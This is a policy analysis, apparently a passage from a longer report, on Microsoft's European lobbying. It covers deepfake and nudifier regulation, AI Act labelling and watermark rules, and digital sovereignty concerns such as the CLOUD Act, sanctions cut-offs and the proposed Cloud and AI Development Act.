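Maria Walsh, an Irish member of the European Parliament, hosted the paper's launch there on 20 March. She praised it as one of the first examples of a technology company "stepping up to the plate" on the issue. She also wanted EU law to cover the creation of deepfakes, which goes beyond Microsoft's request about nudity. The 2024 directive applies when someone makes the content accessible to the public, so a person who makes a deepfake and keeps it private may not be breaking the law.

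Linde discussed the proposals again on 9 April at a breakfast debate in Brussels. According to the organiser's summary, the European Internet Forum's *Protecting the public from abusive AI-generated content* (2025), she acknowledged that technology companies both contribute to the problem and help to solve it. She also called for making it a crime to remove watermarks and similar markers. The white paper had already supported penalties for deceptively removing metadata, although the covering letter only asked policymakers to "examine" a ban. At the debate, Marie Bröckling, an investigative journalist who has made a documentary about deepfake pornography, wanted to hold everyone involved accountable, from app developers to payment processors.

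Microsoft's white paper describes the harm that nudifier apps do but does not propose that the EU ban them or require their developers to prevent abuse. The criminal penalties it proposes are for people who misuse AI, while several of its other proposals would give companies more freedom to process data. It supports the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. It also calls for "stronger controls" on the most advanced deepfake tools but does not explain what these would be.

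Microsoft also says it already tests its systems for possible abuse, blocks harmful prompts, filters content and bans users who break the rules. GitHub, its site for sharing software, prohibits tools designed to make intimate images of people without their consent. Its search engine, Bing, was testing a way to find and remove such images using digital fingerprints supplied by victims. If these measures work as described, they make Microsoft's own services harder to abuse. But the developer of a nudifier app has no reason to adopt them voluntarily, so Bröckling's objection is strong. Punishing users is also necessary, but police would have to find them one at a time, while stopping a single app could prevent thousands of images.

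### What EU law has done since

Lawmakers have since gone further than Microsoft asked. The Commission's original Digital Omnibus proposal contained no ban on nudifiers, but the Council and Parliament each added one in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The ban, which took effect on 2 December, prohibits companies from supplying AI systems intended to make child sexual abuse material, or realistic nude or sexual images, video or audio of an identifiable person without their consent. It also covers a general-purpose image generator if users could foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has not taken adequate steps to prevent it.

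The regulation's preamble lists examples of such steps, such as training a model to refuse, filtering its output and detecting abuse. In 2025, Microsoft had said it used much the same measures. A provider now needs adequate safeguards to sell a system in the EU if the system could foreseeably produce this material.

The ban applies to deployers who use AI to make the prohibited material, but the AI Act's definition of a deployer, quoted by IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, excludes personal, non-professional use. A man who uses an app at home to make a fake nude of a colleague is therefore outside the ban, although the company that supplies the app is not. His case is left to criminal law, so Microsoft's request that governments cover nudity in their national laws still matters.

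Less has changed on some of the other requests. The July 2026 law still uses the 2011 directive's definition of child sexual abuse material, which suggests that the recast had not yet replaced that directive. Changes to data protection law were still before Parliament when members approved the AI amendments in June, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act*. On education, the EU has moved slightly away from Microsoft's position. Microsoft had supported the AI Act's requirement that companies ensure their staff understand AI, but the Omnibus now only requires them to take measures to support that understanding.

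The AI Act's labelling rules, which began to apply in August, were already law when Microsoft published its paper. Providers must mark AI-generated content so that software can recognise it. Deployers must disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. Companies that break these rules risk fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Faegre Drinker (2026).

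A voluntary code published in June explains how to comply, and European Commission (2026) lists Microsoft among the signatories of the section for providers. That section also covers text, which Microsoft in 2023 had wanted to leave out of the transparency rules. It generally requires both signed metadata and watermarks, because neither is reliable enough alone. Signatories must also offer ways to detect their marks, and by February 2027 they must make it easier to tell which company's detector to use.

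IPTC thinks C2PA is the only technology that fits the code's description of signed metadata. This is close to what Microsoft wanted, since it had asked for the code to draw on the work of the coalition behind C2PA. But the match is weak evidence of Microsoft's influence, because the coalition already had more than 180 members, including Google and the BBC.

The code also contains a milder version of the ban on removing metadata. Signatories must not intentionally remove existing marks from content that their AI systems transform, and their terms of use must forbid users to remove them. A user who removes them anyway breaks a contract, but the code does not make this a crime. Slaughter and May (2026) notes that the code merely encourages online platforms to keep the metadata, and that it is unclear who would be liable if somebody removed the marks from a deepfake and spread it widely.

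## Digital sovereignty and Europe's dependence on American cloud services

Digital sovereignty is a state's or organisation's ability to control its own data and digital systems, though people disagree about how much control that takes. In Europe the argument is mostly about the cloud, meaning storage, computing power and software that customers rent over the internet instead of running themselves. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) says three non-EU companies hold over 70% of the European cloud market. European providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has stayed there. The three companies are Microsoft, Amazon and Google. The argument therefore threatens Microsoft's sales, and a July 2026 job advertisement for its Brussels office lists easing concerns about digital sovereignty among the duties.

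### Linde's argument and the example of Ukraine

In the interview Microsoft published in October 2022, Linde called scrutiny of Europe's reliance on US technology "valid". She said European governments and businesses should never compromise on their capacity for self-determination. But she said the only way to keep sovereignty is sometimes to work with others, including trusted cloud providers that can spread data and operations across borders.

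Her example was Ukraine, whose government data centre Russia attacked with cruise missiles and cyberattacks early in the war. According to Linde, Ukraine kept its civil and military operations going because it had "pre-emptively" moved its digital infrastructure abroad, to the public cloud. Data centres across Europe now hold its vital data.

This is good evidence that storing data abroad can protect a state, since a government that keeps all its data in one building can lose it in a single missile strike. However, the protection came from distance and duplication, which a European company with enough data centres could also have provided. The example also offers little evidence about what happens when a customer is in conflict with the US government itself, which is what worries other European governments. Russia was the attacker, and the US government was supporting Ukraine. Microsoft was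 also providing much of its help for free, and had given more than $500 million in technology and financial assistance by April 2025.

Linde's predecessor, Klynge, had made a similar concession in 2020, when he wrote that the concerns behind digital sovereignty "are legitimate" and should be the starting point for any conversation about it. He cited Commissioner Margrethe Vestager for the view that sovereignty means having the final say over the rules for all technology companies, not necessarily doing everything in Europe. Linde's version is instead about keeping a state running, but both leave room for Microsoft as a supplier. Klynge's version is incomplete, because a US company must also obey US law, whatever the EU decides.

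The 2022 interview is Linde's fullest known statement on the subject. The programme for her 2026 panel at the Copenhagen Democracy Summit does not include her remarks. Other executives have since spoken for Microsoft, including its head of responsible AI, who said in July 2026 that AI sovereignty "doesn't mean doing it alone", according to Euronews' *How Microsoft believes AI sovereignty can bridge the global divide* (2026).

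### How US law reaches data and services in Europe

European governments worry about two kinds of US order, one to hand over data and one to stop a service.

Under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 US law, a US cloud company that receives a valid warrant or subpoena must hand over data it controls, wherever the servers are. An American prosecutor investigating a fraud could therefore demand emails that Microsoft stores in Dublin without going through the Irish authorities, even if EU data protection law forbids the transfer.

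Microsoft takes partial credit for the CLOUD Act, which Congress passed before the US Supreme Court could rule on the company's challenge to a warrant for emails on Irish servers. In its 2025 announcement, Microsoft overstated the law's protection by saying that it "guarantees our right to object" to demands that conflict with EU law. The Act's special procedure for such objections covers only conflicts with the laws of countries that have an agreement with the United States, as the UK and Australia do. The EU has none, so Microsoft would have to rely on judges' general practice of weighing foreign law. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, called in April 2025 for the EU and the United States to reach an agreement that year. *The EU Cloud and AI Development Act* (Propp, 2026), an analysis by a former US diplomat who now teaches EU law, reports that the talks had stalled by June 2026.

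An order to stop a service would most likely come through sanctions. US companies generally may not serve people or organisations on their government's sanctions list. In February 2025, the US government imposed sanctions over the International Criminal Court's arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Officials of the court, which sits in The Hague, lost access to Visa, Mastercard, Amazon and other services. Many Europeans took this as proof that the US could use their dependence against them, a possibility that became known as the "kill switch".

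Choosing a European provider reduces these risks but does not remove them. Propp points out that Belgium, Denmark, France and others can also demand evidence stored abroad, and that the French cloud company OVH says it complies with the CLOUD Act. Propp also mentions a US provider that cut off a customer outside the EU because of EU sanctions. Propp does not name the provider, but the description fits Microsoft, which in July 2025 suspended services to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. Microsoft restored them within days, after Nayara went to court in Delhi.

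### The European Digital Commitments

Smith announced Microsoft's response on 30 April 2025, in a blog post and at a Brussels event held by the Atlantic Council, an American think tank. Microsoft said it would increase its European data-centre capacity by 40% in two years, giving it more than 200 data centres in 16 countries. A board of European nationals only would oversee its European data-centre operations. Microsoft also promised to contest in court any government order to suspend or cease its cloud operations in Europe, and said it would write this promise into its contracts with national governments and the Commission.

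As a last resort, European partners would keep services running, using a copy of Microsoft's code stored in Switzerland. Microsoft already worked with two such partners, Bleu in France, owned by Capgemini and Orange, and Delos in Germany, owned by SAP. French or German staff operate their cloud services, which use Microsoft's technology.

Smith called a cut-off "exceedingly unlikely" and said officials in Washington had told him they had never heard the idea before. An audience member asked what Microsoft would do if it could not rely on US courts. Smith replied that he had great confidence in their independence.

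A year later, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel, Microsoft's president and deputy general counsel for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, reported progress on most of this in *One year on*. The court promise was now in the contracts, the European board was in place, and Microsoft had agreed a partnership with Delos to keep services going in a crisis. They also described Data Guardian, a system that requires staff living in Europe to approve and monitor all remote access by Microsoft engineers to systems holding European customers' data. Microsoft was still rolling out this kind of oversight in October 2026, according to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026). By then it was also offering AI and software-development tools that customers can run on their own hardware.

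The progress report does not mention the Swiss copy of the code. It also gives no results from the independent auditor that Microsoft promised in 2025 would check its commitments to Europe.

### A US order against a European ministry

Suppose a European justice ministry keeps its email and case files on Microsoft's ordinary public cloud. The ministry helps arrest a foreign politician on an International Criminal Court warrant, and the US government sanctions the ministry.

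Microsoft's promise might not apply. The published wording covers an order to "suspend or cease cloud operations in Europe", whereas these sanctions would forbid US companies to deal with one customer. The contracts may be more precise. Microsoft has made a similar pledge to Canada that mentions executive orders and government clients, according to *Whose Law Governs Canadian Data?*, a Canadian policy paper.

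If the promise does apply, Microsoft must go to court promptly. This is valuable because Microsoft has better lawyers and more experience in US courts than the ministry. But a lawsuit doesn't suspend sanctions by itself. Microsoft would need a judge to block them temporarily, and US judges usually give the president wide discretion in foreign policy. Microsoft has not promised to break US law by serving the ministry in the meantime. The European board could object, but Microsoft Corporation owns the European companies, supplies their software and has to obey the sanctions.

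If Microsoft loses in court, its partners are supposed to take over. Microsoft says this arrangement is for cases where a court requires it to suspend services, so the ministry could be without email between the start of the sanctions and a ruling. To run the service, a partner would need servers, engineers who understand the system and a copy of the ministry's data, as well as the code. It would also have to fix new security flaws without Microsoft's help. Bleu or Delos could do this much more easily than a company starting from scratch.

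The US government might instead demand the ministry's files. Microsoft has promised to challenge such a demand if it has a legal basis, and to compensate customers if it discloses their data in breach of EU law. Encryption with keys that only the ministry could use would protect it better, because Microsoft could then hand over only unreadable data. Encryption would not help if the service stopped, so the ministry would also need its own recent backups and a way to run its most important systems without Microsoft.

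### What critics say, and how Microsoft answers

Forrester's *Microsoft Races To Reassure Anxious Tech Execs In Europe* welcomed Microsoft's plan for a deputy chief information security officer for Europe, but warned that the post might be "a layer of PR" unless its holder had real authority over security design and the response to attacks. Microsoft appointed Freddy Dezeure, a European based in Europe, in July 2025. Microsoft says that Dezeure coordinates compliance with European cybersecurity rules, which is a narrower job than the one Forrester described.

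Microsoft made a damaging admission on 10 June 2025, when Anton Carniaux, director of public and legal affairs at Microsoft France, testified under oath to a French Senate inquiry. He said he could not guarantee that Microsoft would never pass French data to the US government without France's consent, though this had never happened, Kunert reported in The Register. The answer was honest, and any US provider would have to give the same one. It is consistent with Microsoft's promise to fight such demands, but it shows that nobody can guarantee the company would succeed.

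The other dispute concerned the International Criminal Court. The Associated Press reported in May 2025, two weeks after Smith's speech, that Microsoft had cancelled the email address of the court's sanctioned prosecutor, Karim Khan, and that he had moved to a Swiss provider. Microsoft replied that it had never stopped or suspended its services to the court. Both statements can be true, because Microsoft could cut off Khan's email while still serving the court. As in the ministry example, sanctions can cut off the person who matters most while Microsoft's operations in Europe continue as normal.

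Some public bodies have decided to stop using Microsoft products. The International Criminal Court said in 2025 that it would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, a German open-source package. In October 2025 the German state of Schleswig-Holstein finished moving its administration's email, more than 40,000 mailboxes, from Microsoft to open-source programs.

In 2023, the French data protection authority and courts accepted that only Microsoft had the technical capability to run France's Health Data Hub, which holds French residents' health data. By June 2026, France had decided to move it to a French provider. This suggests that the dependence was real but that a determined government can end it within a few years. Smith said in Brussels that "we don't get a vote" on such decisions, and his general answer is that governments will make their own choices and Microsoft will adapt.

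### The Cloud and AI Development Act

The Commission proposed the Cloud and AI Development Act on 3 June 2026. It aims partly to triple the EU's data-centre capacity within five to seven years. The part that matters most to Microsoft would create four "assurance levels" for cloud services that public bodies buy. National governments would assess which uses need which level, with guidance from the Commission, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes sovereignty risk assessments for public cloud services*. The table shows the main criteria for each level, from the European Commission's *Annexes to the Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), and the Commission's estimates, reported by Propp, of how many public contracts would fall under each.

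| Level | Main requirements | Share of contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An EU-based company keeps the data in the EU. No foreign law makes it report software flaws to a foreign government before attackers have used them | About 70% |
| 2 | The provider prevents foreign access to data, foreign disruption of the service and enforcement of foreign sanctions | About 20% |
| 3 | No foreign control of the provider, with a possible exception for approved countries | Under 10% |
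| 4 | No foreign control of the provider's components and products either | About 1% |

Microsoft's European subsidiaries already meet most level 1 requirements, though Propp thinks the rule on software flaws may conflict with US law. Level 2 would be much harder because it requires a provider to prevent access and disruption. Microsoft promises only to contest them, and Carniaux's testimony suggests the company could not honestly promise more for its ordinary cloud. Bleu and Delos have a better chance of reaching the higher levels because Microsoft doesn't own them, but their reliance on its software would probably rule out level 4.

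The draft's exceptions would also let a public body buy from a provider below the required level if it had no adequate alternative, which is how Microsoft came to run the Health Data Hub. Even without exceptions, levels 3 and 4 together cover less than 11% of contracts. OVH has estimated that, to reach a competitive size, European providers need about 15% of public procurement reserved for them.

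*The Cloud and AI Development Act Proposal*, a report by Irion and Zuzanna Warso for the think tank Open Future (2026), concludes that the draft is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build a European alternative. The European Commission's own quality reviewer, the Regulatory Scrutiny Board, gave the supporting analysis a second negative opinion in *Impact assessment / Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), but the Commission went ahead.

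Technology associations criticized the draft from the opposite side. *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026) set out the Computer & Communications Industry Association's objections on the day of the proposal. BSA (2026) supported the aim of strengthening Europe's cloud but raised concerns about several key elements.

The Act was still a proposal on 18 November 2026, when the European Parliament last updated its research briefing, *Cloud and AI development act* (2026). Parliament had presented a report on it a week earlier, according to Euronews' *La UE quiere más soberanía en la nube y la IA* (2026). Euronews' *EU lawmakers seek to boost Europe's cloud and AI infrastructure* (2026) reported that members wanted the law to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help European companies compete. Microsoft also faces a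 separate Commission investigation, opened in November 2025, into whether its cloud services and Amazon's should come under the Digital Markets Act.

Microsoft has no known public position paper on the Cloud and AI Development Act. Propp reports that US cloud providers have privately complained about it to the US Commerce Department, but does not name them. The closest thing to a Microsoft position is Smith's 2025 argument that Europe does not need to build everything itself. Smith compared Europe to Microsoft, which failed to make a successful phone and then prospered by writing software for other companies' phones. He argued that Europe should likewise use AI to strengthen the industries it already leads, such as machine tools, chemicals and cars. This is a reasonable argument about where to invest, but it does not address the worry about control, because a ministry that loses its cloud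 provider may be unable to work at all, while Microsoft would only have lost some sales if Apple had removed its programs from the iPhone.
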